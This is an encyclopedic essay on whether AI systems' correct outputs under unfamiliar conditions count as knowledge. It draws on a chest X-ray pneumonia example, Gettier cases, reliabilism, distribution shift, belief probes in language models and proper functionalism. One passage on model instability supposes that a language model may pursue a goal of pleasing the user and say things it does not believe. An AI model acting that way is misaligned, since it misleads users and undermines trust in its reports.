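# Whether AI systems' correct outputs count as knowledge when produced under unfamiliar conditions

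## Knowledge, luck and unfamiliar inputs

Epistemologists, the philosophers who study knowledge, distinguish knowing something from just being right about it. Someone who correctly guesses the winner of a horse race is right but didn't know who would win. The same distinction applies to machine learning systems, which engineers fit to examples instead of programming with rules. Engineers usually judge a system by how often its answers are correct. When the inputs resemble the examples, a high score is some evidence that the correct answers aren't due to luck. It is weaker evidence in unfamiliar ("out of distribution") conditions, where the inputs or surroundings differ from those in training. A correct answer there may come from what the system learned or from luck.

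In this section's invented example, engineers train a system on chest X-rays from one hospital to report whether a patient has pneumonia. Another hospital installs it, and the system correctly reports that a patient there has pneumonia. The example can continue in three ways.

- **The lung case.** The system responds to the shadow that the infection casts in the lung. The new hospital has a different scanner, so its images look slightly different, but its patients have the same diseases in the same proportions.
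- **The scanner-mark case.** The system responds to a mark that the scanner prints in the corner of the image. At the training hospital the mark went with pneumonia, because staff used that scanner for the sickest patients. The new hospital happens to have a similar habit, so the mark goes with pneumonia there too.
- **The look-alike case.** The system responds to the lung. But many patients at the new hospital have another disease, for which the system would also report pneumonia. This patient happens not to be one of them.

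The output is the same word each time, and each time it is true.

The scanner mark example resembles a real case. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, studied 158,323 chest radiographs from three American hospital systems. They trained a neural network to identify where an image came from, and it was right for 99.95% of those from the National Institutes of Health (NIH). One clue was a metal token that technicians place in the corner of the image. Pneumonia appeared in 34.2% of the images from Mount Sinai Hospital but only 1.2% of those from the NIH, so ranking patients by hospital alone scored 0.861 on the two sets combined. This score is the probability that a randomly chosen patient with pneumonia ranks above a randomly chosen patient without it, and 0.5 is chance. For the look-alike case, Vandenburgh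 (2023), in *Machine Learning and Knowledge*, imagines a similar example, a Covid detector that mistakes SARS for Covid and does well until it is used in a hospital with many SARS patients.

### Why a true answer can fall short of knowledge

Most modern discussion starts from the definition of knowledge as justified true belief. *Is Justified True Belief Knowledge?* (Gettier, 1963) argues against the following version of it: a person S knows a proposition P if and only if P is true, S believes P, and S is justified in believing P.

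Gettier's argument assumes that one can be justified in believing something false, and that a belief correctly deduced from a justified belief is also justified. In his example, Smith and Jones have applied for a job. Smith has strong evidence that Jones will get it, and he has counted ten coins in Jones's pocket. He concludes that the man who will get the job has ten coins in his pocket. But Smith gets the job, and he too has ten coins in his pocket, though he doesn't know it. His conclusion is true and justified, but it is not knowledge, because what makes it true has nothing to do with his evidence.

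*Justified True Belief* (Verhaegh, 2025) casts doubt on the textbook account, given in OpenStax's *Knowledge*, that Plato's definition of knowledge as justified true belief was accepted for two thousand years until Gettier refuted it. Verhaegh studied nine English-language epistemology textbooks published between 1899 and 1959 and found that they rarely tried to define knowledge; many philosophers of the period denied that knowledge was a kind of belief at all. So a theory of knowledge that drops justification, truth or belief is less unusual than it may look.

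In 1948, Bertrand Russell published a simpler example than Gettier's. A man looks at a stopped clock at a moment when it happens to show the right time. If the clock has a reputation for keeping good time, his belief is justified as well as true, but he still does not know what time it is.

One early repair, which OpenStax credits to Gilbert Harman, adds that the believer must not have reasoned through a falsehood, such as "this clock is going". That handles Smith and the clock, but it has little to grip on in a system that turns an array of pixels into a score without stating premises on the way. A different response has proved easier to apply to machines. It looks past the reasons a believer could give, to facts about how the belief arose, of which the believer may be quite unaware. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reliabilist Epistemology* (2008) traces the idea through several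 authors, among them David Armstrong, who in 1973 compared a belief that reliably indicates the truth to a thermometer that reliably indicates the temperature. Its best-known version is the process reliabilism that Alvin Goldman proposed in 1979, on which a belief is justified if a reliable process produced it. For a process m and a set of cases C:

reliability of m over C = (true outputs of m in C) ÷ (all outputs of m in C)

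Goldman left the required value vague, though it must be well above one half. C may include only actual cases (the frequency reading) or also cases that could have arisen (the propensity reading).

The formula gives a definite reliability only if C is definite. Suppose that 90 of every 100 pneumonia reports are true at the training hospital, but only 45 of every 100 at the new one, where the look-alike disease is common. Reliability is then 0.9 at the training hospital, 0.45 at the new one and 0.675 over equal numbers of reports from both, though the system has not changed. Epistemologists therefore have to specify a range of evaluation, the set of cases over which they measure reliability. Which outputs they count matters just as much. Vandenburgh points out that if 2% of patients have a disease, a model that almost never reports it will be right nearly all the time, even if its outputs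 have little or no connection to the disease.

Goldman offered this as a theory of justification, and most epistemologists hold that knowledge requires more. In the stopped clock case, the man uses a reliable method, reading a clock, but still doesn't know the time. Vandenburgh argues that a user who relies on an accurate X-ray model can be in a similar position. The man's bad luck comes from his surroundings, however, whereas a model that responds to the wrong feature depends on luck because of how it works.

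### Training, test set and deployment

Machine learning has its own theory of reliability, which Grote, Genin and Sullivan explain for philosophers in *Reliability in Machine Learning*. Engineers collect pairs (X, Y), here an X-ray and the correct diagnosis, and assume that the pairs are drawn at random from a probability distribution P. They use part of the data, the training set, to pick a function f that turns images into diagnoses. The accuracy of f is the probability that f(X) = Y for a new pair drawn from P. This accuracy is the reliabilist's ratio, and P sets the range of evaluation.

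To estimate accuracy, engineers hold back a second part of the data, the test set, and count successes on it. If they never use the test set to choose f, then by Hoeffding's inequality, the probability that the success rate on n test cases differs from the true accuracy by δ or more is at most 2·exp(−2nδ²). For a thousand cases and a gap of five percentage points, this bound is about 1.3%.

The guarantee covers cases drawn from the distribution P. In deployment, the system is used on real cases, which often come from some other distribution. Grote and colleagues stress that the theory guarantees nothing about those cases, so we can only test the system under various conditions and see what happens.

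### Kinds of unfamiliarity

A distribution shift is a difference between the statistics of the training data and those of the cases met in use. The usual way to sort shifts starts from the two ways of factoring a joint distribution:

P(X, Y) = P(X) · P(Y|X) = P(Y) · P(X|Y)

*Investigating the Robustness of Knowledge Tracing Models* (2025), a study of software that models students' learning, gives the standard names, which depend on the factor that changes.

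**Changed inputs**, or covariate shift, means that the distribution of images, P(X), changes while the probability of each label given an image, P(Y|X), stays the same. New scanners are a standard example. The term covers two different situations, and *Causality matters in medical imaging* (2019) separates them by introducing the patient's actual anatomy, Z. If the hospital sees older patients, P(Z) changes. If it buys a new scanner, P(X|Z) changes, so the same chest produces a different image. The lung case is of the second kind, since only the scanner changes.

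**A changed mix of cases**, or label shift, occurs when P(Y) changes while P(X|Y) stays the same. For example, pneumonia may become more or less common but look the same in images. By Bayes' theorem, this also changes how strongly an image supports a diagnosis. Zech and colleagues tested a model trained on NIH images at both the NIH and Mount Sinai, setting the threshold each time so that it caught about 95% of pneumonia cases. The model cleared similar shares of patients without pneumonia, 24.7% at the NIH and 21.2% at Mount Sinai. But its positive reports were correct 1.5% of the time at the NIH and 40.1% of the time at Mount Sinai, mostly because pneumonia was much more common there.

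The look-alike case fits under this heading only if one counts the other disease as a separate label. Under the system's two labels, the appearance of patients *without* pneumonia, P(X | no pneumonia), has changed. The name of a shift thus depends partly on how one divides the possible answers into labels.

**Concept shift** is a change in the relation between input and answer, where P(Y|X) changes while P(X) stays the same. Grote and colleagues mention the mutations of the Covid virus, after which many early symptoms lost their predictive value, though in practice P(X) will have changed too. The standard of correctness can also change while the patients stay the same. In Zech and colleagues' data, a Mount Sinai image was labeled positive whenever the radiologist had mentioned pneumonia as a possibility, a looser rule than the other two sites used. The same output for the same chest image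 can therefore be "wrong" at one hospital and "right" at another.

Someone can deliberately alter an input so slightly that the correct answer stays the same but the system's answer changes. Vandenburgh cites a method that changes a classifier's answer by altering one pixel.

A new task changes the set of possible answers from Y to another set, Y′, as when a doctor wants the pneumonia system to find broken ribs. The old accuracy figure doesn't apply to the new task. Grote and colleagues doubt that anyone can still draw a clear line between inside and outside the training distribution for foundation models, which are very large systems that engineers train on much of the internet and then adapt to many tasks.

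The scanner-mark case fits none of these very well. The danger is that the relation between the mark and the disease could change, but at the new hospital it has not. Someone who compared the two hospitals' statistics might find nothing wrong.

It is also sometimes hard to tell which shift has occurred. A new scanner and a change in the frequency of disease can disturb a model's outputs in similar ways, according to *Automatic dataset shift identification to support safe deployment of medical imaging AI* (2024). Staff who only tracked how often the system reported pneumonia could therefore mistake the look-alike case for the lung case. It also makes no sense to demand reliability under every possible shift because, as *Factorizable joint shift revisited* (2026) notes, meaningful prediction is not feasible without some assumption about the nature of the shift.

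Recent results from real hospitals are mixed. Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026), in *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, trained two networks on NIH images and tested them at Stanford and at two hospitals in Hanoi. The networks mostly kept their ability to rank sick patients above healthy ones. On the measure described above, one network fell from 0.857 to 0.824 at Stanford and rose from 0.829 to 0.893 in Hanoi, perhaps because the labels there were cleaner. The thresholds for reporting a disease transferred poorly. At Stanford the same network caught only 0.8% of cases of fluid in the lungs, down from 42.4%, though it still ranked those patients well. *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes the opposite failure, in which models still caught disease but raised more false alarms. A claim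 that a model was reliable at a new hospital therefore needs to specify which output it refers to.

### The system's knowledge and the user's

Much of the philosophical literature on AI systems is about the people who use them, and it is easy to confuse questions about the users with questions about the systems. When a system correctly reports that a patient has pneumonia and a doctor believes it, one can ask whether the system knows this, whether the doctor comes to know it, and whether the doctor is justified in believing it.

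Two accounts of when doctors may trust a model's outputs do not require the model itself to have knowledge. Defenders of computational reliabilism, which Grote and colleagues trace to work by Juan Durán and Nico Formanek, hold that users are justified in trusting outputs when there are enough safeguards, such as validation, robustness tests, a record of successful use and expert judgement. Vandenburgh requires more than justification, arguing that a model deserves trust only if its users are in a position to know that its outputs are correct.

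The answers can differ for the system and the person using it. A person can learn the temperature from a thermometer, though few would say the thermometer knows it. In the look-alike case, a doctor who has read excellent test results and has heard nothing about the other disease is in roughly the same position as the man looking at the clock. She has good grounds for her belief, but they don't settle whether she knows. If a colleague has wrongly told her that the system is broken and she disregards its report, she learns nothing from it, whether or not the system knows.

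If the doctor simply believes whatever the system reports, arguments about how the output was produced, and how easily it could have been false, apply to both her belief and the output. Arguments about her reasons, or about whether there is a believer at all, do not carry over from one to the other.

Philosophers disagree about what knowledge requires besides truth, and few would accept every proposed condition. The first condition, for a machine, is that it have a state that could be knowledge, such as a belief or something close enough to one. Some philosophers require normal functioning, meaning that the process works in the way that explains why it was selected, trained or designed. They also require normal conditions, meaning those relative to which the process has its function. Others require safety, meaning that the answer could not easily have been wrong. Still others require that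 the success come from competence rather than from a shortcut, which is a feature, like the scanner's mark, that accompanies the right answer in the training data but has no proper connection with it.

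## Whether a machine has anything that could be knowledge

On most accounts, someone who knows something also believes it. If so, a system can know that a patient has pneumonia only if it believes this or has some state close enough to a belief. The word "pneumonia" on the screen isn't itself a belief, since a printed page can contain a true sentence without having any beliefs.

The X-ray system has other candidates for knowledge. During training, engineers adjust the network's weights, the numbers that determine how it processes any image, and then leave them fixed. Each new image produces activations, temporary values inside the network, which lead to a score. The software compares the score with a threshold and prints a word. In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein (2024) consider where beliefs could be in large language models, which engineers train to predict the next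 word of a text. Philosophers distinguish dispositional beliefs, which people have even when they are asleep, from occurrent ones, which are active at the moment. The paper suggests that a model's weights store dispositional representations and that its activations are occurrent ones. The X-ray system's weights contain nothing about a patient who arrives after training, so a belief about that patient would have to be occurrent.

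The choice of which occurrent state to count as a belief also matters. At Stanford, a network in Chapagai and colleagues' study still generally scored patients with fluid in their lungs higher than patients without it, but reported fluid in almost none of the patients who had it. If the network's beliefs were its yes-or-no reports, it was wrong about nearly all of those patients. If its beliefs were graded, like its scores, it retained much of what it had learned.

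Some philosophers would not count any of these states as beliefs. Grace Helton, whose argument Goldstein and Levinstein discuss, holds that a belief must be able to change in response to strong counter-evidence. Goldstein and Levinstein reply that language models can do this within a conversation, since they adjust to corrections and examples that users give them. That reply doesn't apply to the X-ray system. If a laboratory test rules out pneumonia, the doctor can't give the network that result, and the same image will get the same score.

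### What the state is about

A belief that a patient has pneumonia has to be about pneumonia. In the scanner-mark case, it isn't clear that anything in the system is about pneumonia, and theories of representation give different answers.

According to informational theories, a state can represent something only if it carries information about it. Goldstein and Levinstein explain that Fred Dretske requires the state, together with suitable background conditions, to guarantee that the thing is so. Other philosophers require only that the state make it more probable. By this looser standard, the internal state in the scanner-mark case carries information about pneumonia, because the mark correlates with the disease at both hospitals. But it also carries information about the mark, and more reliably.

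Jerry Fodor's theory offers a way to choose between the two. A painted mule may make someone think "zebra", but only because zebras make them think it, so the thought is about zebras. In the scanner-mark case, patients with pneumonia trigger the system's state only because their images have the mark. By Fodor's test, the state is about the mark, and the system has no belief about pneumonia. The look-alike case is harder. If the other disease triggers the state only because it resembles pneumonia, the state is about pneumonia and sometimes misfires. But if both diseases trigger it through a shadow they share, it may just be about shadows of that kind.

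The engineers and doctors take the system's report in the scanner-mark case to be about pneumonia, and it can be a true statement about pneumonia even if the system has no belief about pneumonia. Goldstein and Levinstein give the example of a person who has beliefs but speaks no French, and who reads French sentences aloud by their sound. Whether those sentences mean anything is a separate question from what the speaker believes.

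### Instrumental knowledge

In 2024 the cognitive scientist Ilker Yildirim and the philosopher L. A. Paul proposed that language models have a less demanding kind of knowledge, which they called *instrumental* knowledge. It consists in certain abilities, such as producing the right text in a particular kind of task. They contrasted it with *worldly* knowledge, the ordinary human kind, which draws on a structured model of things and their causes.

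If instrumental knowledge consists in abilities, the X-ray system may have some, since it can often tell images of patients with pneumonia from those of patients without it. Whether it does depends partly on which abilities count. If any ability counted, a thermostat would have knowledge too, because it can tell warm rooms from cold ones.

An ability to do a particular kind of task also leaves open what happens outside that task. If the task is to read chest X-rays from the training hospital, the new hospital is outside it in all three X-ray cases, and success at the task doesn't settle whether the system knows anything there. If the task is to read chest X-rays in general, the new hospital is inside it, but the system's record at one hospital is weak evidence of such a broad ability. In the scanner-mark case, the system succeeds at both hospitals, so success alone can't distinguish that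 case from the lung case.

Goddu, Noë and Thompson (2024), in *LLMs don't know anything*, reject even Yildirim and Paul's modest proposal. They object to the word "instrumental", which psychologists use for what humans and other animals learn from the results of their own actions, as when a rat learns that pressing a lever brings food. Someone with this knowledge can affect what happens. Goddu and colleagues argue that guessing what comes next is a different ability, and that no amount of it adds up to an understanding of causes.

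They illustrate this with lights on a wall that repeatedly turn green, yellow, then red. After red, an observer can predict green without understanding that a traffic light outside produces the sequence, or what would change it. In their view, human children get the idea of a cause from their own and other people's purposeful actions, and a language model has nothing like this.

The example supports a narrower conclusion than the title of their letter. The observer doesn't know why the lights change, but we would naturally say she knows green is next. If so, prediction without causal understanding can still be knowledge of something. The X-ray system's report likewise covers only whether a patient has pneumonia, not what causes the disease. The missing understanding matters in unfamiliar conditions. If the traffic light switches to flashing yellow at night, someone who knows about traffic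 lights may expect it, while someone who has only seen the sequence will keep predicting green.

Yildirim and Paul's distinction already allows for part of this objection, since they don't equate instrumental knowledge with an understanding of the world. They treat worldly knowledge as a matter of degree, and suggest that a language model might acquire some by building a model of the world where its tasks make that worthwhile. Goddu and colleagues note that Yildirim and Paul say it takes "a leap of faith" to think that language models grasp real causes. If models do acquire worldly knowledge this way, they will have least of it where their training tasks didn't call for it, as is often the case in unfamiliar conditions. For example, a network that can identify pneumonia at one hospital from a scanner's mark would gain little on that task from a model of the lung.

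### Five definitions and a survey

Computer scientists often test what a language model "knows" by having it complete sentences such as "The capital of Germany is" and counting a correct completion as knowledge of the fact. In *Defining Knowledge*, Fierro, Dhar and colleagues (2024) point out that the same model may answer "Berlin" to one wording and "Hamburg" to another. They took five definitions of knowledge from philosophers and turned each into a condition for a model to know a proposition. They also asked philosophers and computer scientists how much they agreed with each definition.

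| Knowledge is... | What a language model would need | Philosophers | Computer scientists |
|---|---|---|---|
| true belief (Crispin Sartwell) | high confidence in p and in everything that follows from p, and no belief that conflicts with p | 49% disagreed | 52% agreed |
| justified true belief (Robert Nozick) | high confidence in p, and a justification that people can at least partly interpret | 47% agreed, 34% disagreed | 57% agreed |
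| a basic state that has no definition in other terms (Timothy Williamson) | p in its "knowledge bank" | 84% disagreed | 57% disagreed |
| belief from intellectual virtue (Linda Zagzebski) | high confidence in p, caused only by a concern for truth | 62% agreed | 57% agreed |
| belief that leads to correct predictions (J. L. Austin) | probably, a true belief in p and in the relevant things that follow from it | 60% disagreed | 36% disagreed, 31% agreed |

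All of these conditions except the "knowledge bank" also require p to be true. High confidence means confidence in p compared with the alternatives, since a model may give a fairly high probability to any grammatical sentence.

Some of the translations are stricter or looser than the originals. Sartwell holds that no one can hold a belief in isolation, so someone who believes a mathematical conjecture must have some related beliefs. Fierro and colleagues turn this into a requirement to believe *everything* that follows from p, which no human could meet. Williamson's view that knowledge is a basic state doesn't imply that it is stored in a bank of propositions, so the heavy vote against the translated definition may not be a vote against his view.

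The condition drawn from Zagzebski was the most popular with philosophers, but it is hard to apply to a machine. One could argue that the X-ray system has something like a concern for truth, because its training rewarded correct diagnoses. But the same training also rewarded using the scanner's mark. Fierro and colleagues leave open how to identify intellectual virtue in a model.

To illustrate the definitions, Fierro and colleagues questioned Llama-3-8B, a small and now outdated model. It answered that platypuses are mammals and lay eggs, but also that mammals do not lay eggs. They concluded that it knew platypuses are mammals by the justified-belief and prediction definitions, but not by the true-belief definition. Many people would give the same three answers, taking "mammals do not lay eggs" as a rough generalization, and we would hardly deny that they know a platypus is a mammal. The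 example is therefore better evidence that the definitions conflict than that the model didn't know platypuses are mammals.

Fierro and colleagues recruited the survey's 105 respondents through mailing lists and personal contacts. About 53 were philosophers and 38 were computer scientists. Respondents read a fictional story in which forensic and DNA evidence proves that Francis Bacon wrote *Hamlet*. Then they rated a statement of each definition from 1 (complete disagreement) to 5 (complete agreement). In the table's percentages, ratings of 1 or 2 count as disagreement and ratings of 4 or 5 count as agreement.

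Among the respondents, 54% of the philosophers said language models do not have knowledge now and 11% said they do. The computer scientists were almost evenly split, with 31% saying no and 34% yes. When asked whether language models could have knowledge in theory, 24% of the philosophers said yes and 33% no, compared with 55% and 21% of the computer scientists. Only 22% of the philosophers and 7% of the computer scientists denied that non-human entities can know things, but that question also covers animals.

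The respondents were few and all volunteers, so these numbers are only a rough guide to opinion in either field. The answers about models "now" also concern the models of 2024. Still, many philosophers who denied that existing models know anything would not rule out in principle that a model could. Presumably they denied it because they thought the models of 2024 lacked something, and not just because those models were machines.

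### Evidence of belief inside a model

If a machine could have beliefs, researchers would need a way to detect them. Researchers can offer a person a choice between a dollar if P is true and a dollar if Q is true, and infer from the answer which the person thinks is more likely. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, note that a language model can't receive the dollar and may not care about it. But researchers can inspect and change every number inside a model, which they can't do with a brain.

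Herrmann and Levinstein therefore suggest looking for an internal representation of truth, meaning a way the model marks sentences as true or false and uses those marks to determine its output. The usual tool is a probe, a small separate program that predicts from the model's activations whether the model treats a sentence as true. Herrmann and Levinstein propose four standards that such a representation can meet to varying degrees.

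**Accuracy** means that, on questions where the model should have true beliefs, the representation mostly matches the truth. Herrmann and Levinstein considered requiring reasonable beliefs instead, but chose truth because it is easier to test and because true beliefs better explain why a model succeeds.

A probe's accuracy isn't enough to show that it detects truth, because other properties can coincide with truth in the test data, such as being both true and easy to verify online. When Herrmann and Levinstein added negated sentences like "Paris is not the capital of France" to one set of common facts, the accuracy of an earlier team's probes fell from over 80% to between 40% and 60%. The probes had apparently relied on a shortcut, much as the X-ray system relies on the scanner's mark. Those results concern older models and probes, but the problem is general.

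**Coherence** means that the model's apparent beliefs are roughly consistent and don't depend on wording. The model should judge "the cup is to the right of the dog" and "the dog is to the left of the cup" the same way. The representation should also cover combinations of the sentences it covers, such as two of them joined with "and".

**Use** means that the model relies on the representation the way a person relies on a belief. Researchers can test this by changing the representation and checking whether the output changes. In an example imagined by Herrmann and Levinstein, a model recommends taking an umbrella in the rain. When researchers push its representation of "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards falsehood, it recommends a newspaper instead. This would be evidence that the representation had guided the original answer.

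The X-ray system could easily satisfy versions of the accuracy and use standards, since its score is often right and changing the score changes the report. But it can barely satisfy coherence, because it has only two possible answers and can't process a negation, a conjunction or a reworded claim. By these standards, which are meant for language models, its state at best loosely resembles a belief.

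### One belief state or several

The remaining standard, **uniformity**, is the most directly relevant to unfamiliar conditions. It requires the representation of truth to be the same across subjects, so that a probe that works for statements about numbers also works for statements about cities. In the simplest case, a single direction in activation space would correspond to truth for every subject.

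A probe may work well on familiar subjects but fail on an unfamiliar one, even though the model still answers correctly there. The model may track truth differently on that subject. It may also not track truth there at all, and its correct answers may come from some other source, such as common turns of phrase. Or the model may track truth in the same way on every subject, but in a way too complicated for a simple probe to detect.

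Which of these explanations is correct affects how much a model's good record on familiar subjects supports trusting its answers on unfamiliar ones. If the same state produces the answers on both, its success on familiar subjects is some evidence that it will succeed on the others. If there are two states, the success of one is little evidence about the other, even though "the model believes p" describes both. If no state tracks truth on the unfamiliar subject, the model gives correct answers about it without any belief that could be knowledge.

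In the lung case, researchers could look for the pattern of activations that goes with pneumonia on the old scanner and check whether the same pattern goes with it on the new one. If it does, they have good reason to attribute the system's reports at the two hospitals to one ability. But this wouldn't show that the ability is the right one. The pattern in the scanner-mark case may be just as uniform, because the mark looks the same everywhere.

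Herrmann and Levinstein call uniformity a pragmatic requirement, which makes a representation useful to the people who study it, rather than part of the nature of belief. If a model tracked truth piecemeal, they say, it would have beliefs in some sense, but no single belief-like representation. They also expect better tools to find uniformity where simple probes miss it. Treating uniformity as pragmatic seems right, since people may well use different parts of the brain to judge sums and faces, and we don't conclude that they lack beliefs about either. A lack of uniformity is therefore a weak reason to deny that a machine has beliefs, but a better reason not to count its successes on familiar inputs as evidence about unfamiliar ones. Later experiments on how models represent truth for unfamiliar inputs belong with the question of competence.

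Goldstein and Levinstein describe a case where a model succeeded on a part of its subject that training left out. Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a small language model on lists of moves in the board game Othello, without giving it the rules or a picture of the board. The model learned to produce legal moves. A probe could classify each of the 64 squares as black, white or empty from the model's activations, with an error rate of 1.7%. To test whether the model uses this information, researchers can edit the part of the activations that seems to represent a square and see whether the model's moves change accordingly.

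Every game of Othello begins with one of four moves. The researchers trained a model only on games that began with three of them, and it played equally well in games that began with the fourth. Goldstein and Levinstein take this as evidence that such models do more than memorize. That seems fair, but the result concerns the model's moves, and to establish uniformity one would also want to know that the same probe still decodes the board correctly in those games.

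They give a similar example from arithmetic. Neel Nanda and colleagues trained a network on modular addition, in which numbers wrap around as hours do on a clock. At first it scored 100% on the training problems and poorly on new ones, because it had memorized the answers. After about 10,000 more rounds of training, it had learned a general method and did well on both. Its correct answers then came from one procedure rather than many separate associations, a difference that its score on the training problems alone would not have revealed.

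### Representing and acting

Representations may not be enough for belief. According to interpretationism, a view associated with Daniel Dennett and Donald Davidson, something has beliefs and desires if they best explain its behavior. The two come together, because a belief explains an action only in combination with a desire. The X-ray system does badly by this standard, because it only scores images, and we can explain that without supposing that it wants anything.

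Language models do better, but Goldstein and Levinstein think their instability is perhaps the most serious threat to the claim that they have beliefs. A slight change in the wording of a question can lead to very different behavior. One response is that each conversation creates a separate agent with its own beliefs and goals. Another is that the model has a stable goal, such as pleasing the user, and sometimes says things it doesn't believe. Either could be true, but both make a correct answer weaker evidence that the model has a belief that would survive a change of conditions. If each conversation has its own agent, a good record in earlier conversations may not be the record of the agent now answering.

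Representationalists, such as Fodor and Dretske, care more about whether an internal state has the right content and plays the right role in the system. Goldstein and Levinstein find this standard easier to apply because researchers can look inside a model, but they consider the evidence inconclusive on both views. Herrmann and Levinstein's point about the lack of behavioral evidence is somewhat weaker now than it was in 2024. They wrote that language models don't plan over long periods, but models that work as agents now do.

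Whether language agents have beliefs may depend more on the choice of theory than on new experiments. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) compares two forms of functionalism, which defines mental states by what they do. One form, associated with David Lewis, takes the role of belief from common sense. On this view, many language agents would have beliefs, because their designers built them to store and use sentences in roughly the way people use beliefs. The other form takes the role from scientific psychology. Its supporters may deny that these agents have beliefs, because their internal workings are so unlike those of humans.

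*Deflating Deflationism* (2025) defends a cautious version of the common-sense approach. It argues that because people already talk as if language models know and believe things, we have a reason to accept such descriptions unless something counts against them. It applies this argument only to states that we can understand in undemanding terms, such as knowledge and belief, and calls for more caution about consciousness. This reason is fairly weak in the present context, because a model's instability under unfamiliar wording could count against saying that it knows something.

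### The view that only people know

Goddu, Noë and Thompson's main objection would apply even to a model that met all of Herrmann and Levinstein's standards. "The map does not know the way home", they write, and an abacus isn't clever at arithmetic. The knowledge belongs to the people who build and use these tools. Goddu et al. argue that a language model is also a tool, and that it can't know anything because it isn't an agent. In their view, it performs our tasks and has none of its own, and its answers count as true and relevant only by our standards.

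One common argument against machine knowledge, that a language model can't know anything because it only predicts the next word, is easier to answer than this one. Herrmann and Levinstein reply that it confuses the goal of a system's training with the way the system achieves it. Evolution selected humans for leaving descendants, yet humans track the truth in some areas because doing so helps them reproduce. Hussain, Mata and Wulff (2025), in *A rebuttal of two common deflationary stances against LLM cognition*, similarly object that people dismiss these models as "just" predictors without specifying what capacity they lack. That objection doesn't apply to Goddu and colleagues, who argue that the models lack agency.

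The weak point of Goddu and colleagues' argument is the step from being a tool to having no knowledge. An interpreter at a trial also performs other people's tasks, and she knows what the witness said. They would reply that she has a life and purposes of her own outside the courtroom. She does, but it isn't obvious why knowing what a witness said should depend on that. Their argument is more convincing about the X-ray system than about a language model that works as an agent. Unlike a map, the X-ray system responds to new patients, but that doesn't show it has knowledge, since a thermometer also responds to new temperatures.

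If Goddu and colleagues are right, the system lacks knowledge in all three X-ray cases. Much of the rest of the inquiry would still be worthwhile, because a doctor who wants to know whether her patient has pneumonia needs an instrument whose correct readings aren't lucky. Instruments have functions and can work properly or break down, so arguments about normal functioning and normal conditions still apply to the system. Arguments about safety apply to the doctor's belief, provided she accepts whatever the system reports.

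Arguments about competence need more adjustment, since they require someone who can be credited with the success. An instrument can have a disposition to give correct readings, but on this view the success of forming a true belief belongs to the doctor, and perhaps also to the engineers. In the scanner-mark case, they may all be unaware that the system relies on the mark, which would make it hard to credit the true diagnosis to their skill.

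## Knowledge as normal functioning in normal conditions

The X-ray system is more reliable at one hospital than at another, so anyone who thinks knowledge requires reliability has to decide which cases count. Proper functionalists have a principled way to decide, because they hold that a belief's standing depends on whether the process behind it is working as it is supposed to. They measure the reliability of that process over the conditions in which it has its function, so a process that does badly elsewhere may still be a good one.

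Proper functionalists usually write about *warrant* instead of justification, and they use the word in two ways. For Alvin Plantinga, the best-known of them, warrant is whatever distinguishes knowledge from mere true belief, so a warranted true belief is always knowledge. Tyler Burge and Peter Graham use the word for something weaker, a belief's good standing as a route to truth. In their sense, a warranted belief can be false, and a warranted true belief can fall short of knowledge. Both uses concern the person or system that forms the belief, not whether a doctor may rely on it.

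### Plantinga's four conditions

In *Proper Functionalism*, Boyce and Plantinga argue from examples of beliefs that are true by accident. An aging forest ranger can no longer hear the wind chimes outside his window, but he sometimes hallucinates their sound. One day he hallucinates it while the wind happens to be blowing, and he concludes that it is. He can't tell that anything is wrong, but he doesn't know that the wind is blowing, because his hearing has failed.

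A second example challenges reliabilism. Sam has a brain lesion that gives him many absurd beliefs, along with the belief that he has a lesion. Only people with the lesion come to believe this in this way, so the process is perfectly reliable. Yet Sam has no evidence for his belief, and it doesn't seem to be knowledge. A reliabilist could reply that the process is reliable only if we separate it from the lesion's other effects. Boyce and Plantinga think Sam's belief isn't knowledge because it comes from a malfunction.

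On Plantinga's first approximation, a belief has warrant if and only if it meets four conditions:

1. The faculties that produce the belief are functioning properly.
2. The environment is sufficiently similar to the one for which they have their design.
3. The part of the design plan that governs the belief aims at true beliefs.
4. There is a high objective probability that a belief formed according to that part of the plan, in that sort of environment, is true.

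A design plan specifies how a thing is supposed to work. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Proper Functionalism* explains that Plantinga models it as a set of triples, each giving a circumstance, a response and a purpose. A plan needn't come from a conscious designer, at least to begin with, since biologists talk about how a heart is supposed to work.

The third condition is there because some faculties may serve other purposes, such as survival or relief from suffering. If people recover faster when they are too optimistic about their illness, their optimism may be working as it should, but it doesn't give them knowledge. The fourth rules out bad designs. Boyce and Plantinga imagine an incompetent angel who creates thinking beings whose beliefs are mostly absurd, even though their minds work as the angel planned.

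The environment condition matters most for unfamiliar inputs. A well-designed creature could be in a place where its normal ways of forming beliefs usually produce false ones. If it forms a true belief there, Plantinga would deny that the belief has warrant, and therefore that it is knowledge, even if the creature's faculties are working perfectly.

### The environment of a single belief

Plantinga later realized that these conditions weren't enough. In his example, he parks his Chevrolet van at a Notre Dame football game in a space reserved for the coach, whose staff tow the van away and destroy it. Meanwhile, he has won another Chevrolet van in a contest but hasn't heard the news. When asked what he drives, he says he owns a Chevrolet van. His belief is true, and he is on Earth, the environment that suits human faculties, but he doesn't know that he owns one. The man who reads the stopped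 clock at the right moment is in the same position.

Plantinga therefore distinguished two environments. The large-scale one includes light, air, visible objects and other people. The small-scale one is the detailed circumstances in which someone forms a particular belief. He added a *resolution condition*, which requires the small-scale environment to be favorable to that use of the person's faculties. In another example, you recognize Paul across the street, unaware that his identical twin Peter is visiting. The small-scale environment is unfavorable because your eyesight can't resolve the difference between them.

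It is hard to define "favorable". Plantinga first tried a definition in terms of probability. Let B be the belief and D everything in the small-scale environment that the person's faculties can detect on that occasion. The environment is favorable if it contains no further fact S for which

P(B | D and S) < r,

where r is some reasonably high number. In the twin example, S is the fact that Peter is also nearby. Thad Botham found a counterexample. Suppose that Paul is an only child, but his uncle in London has just told a friend that Paul's identical twin is visiting him. The fact that the uncle said this lowers the probability that you are looking at Paul, so by the definition you don't know that you are. But a lie told thousands of miles away surely can't stop you from recognizing Paul.

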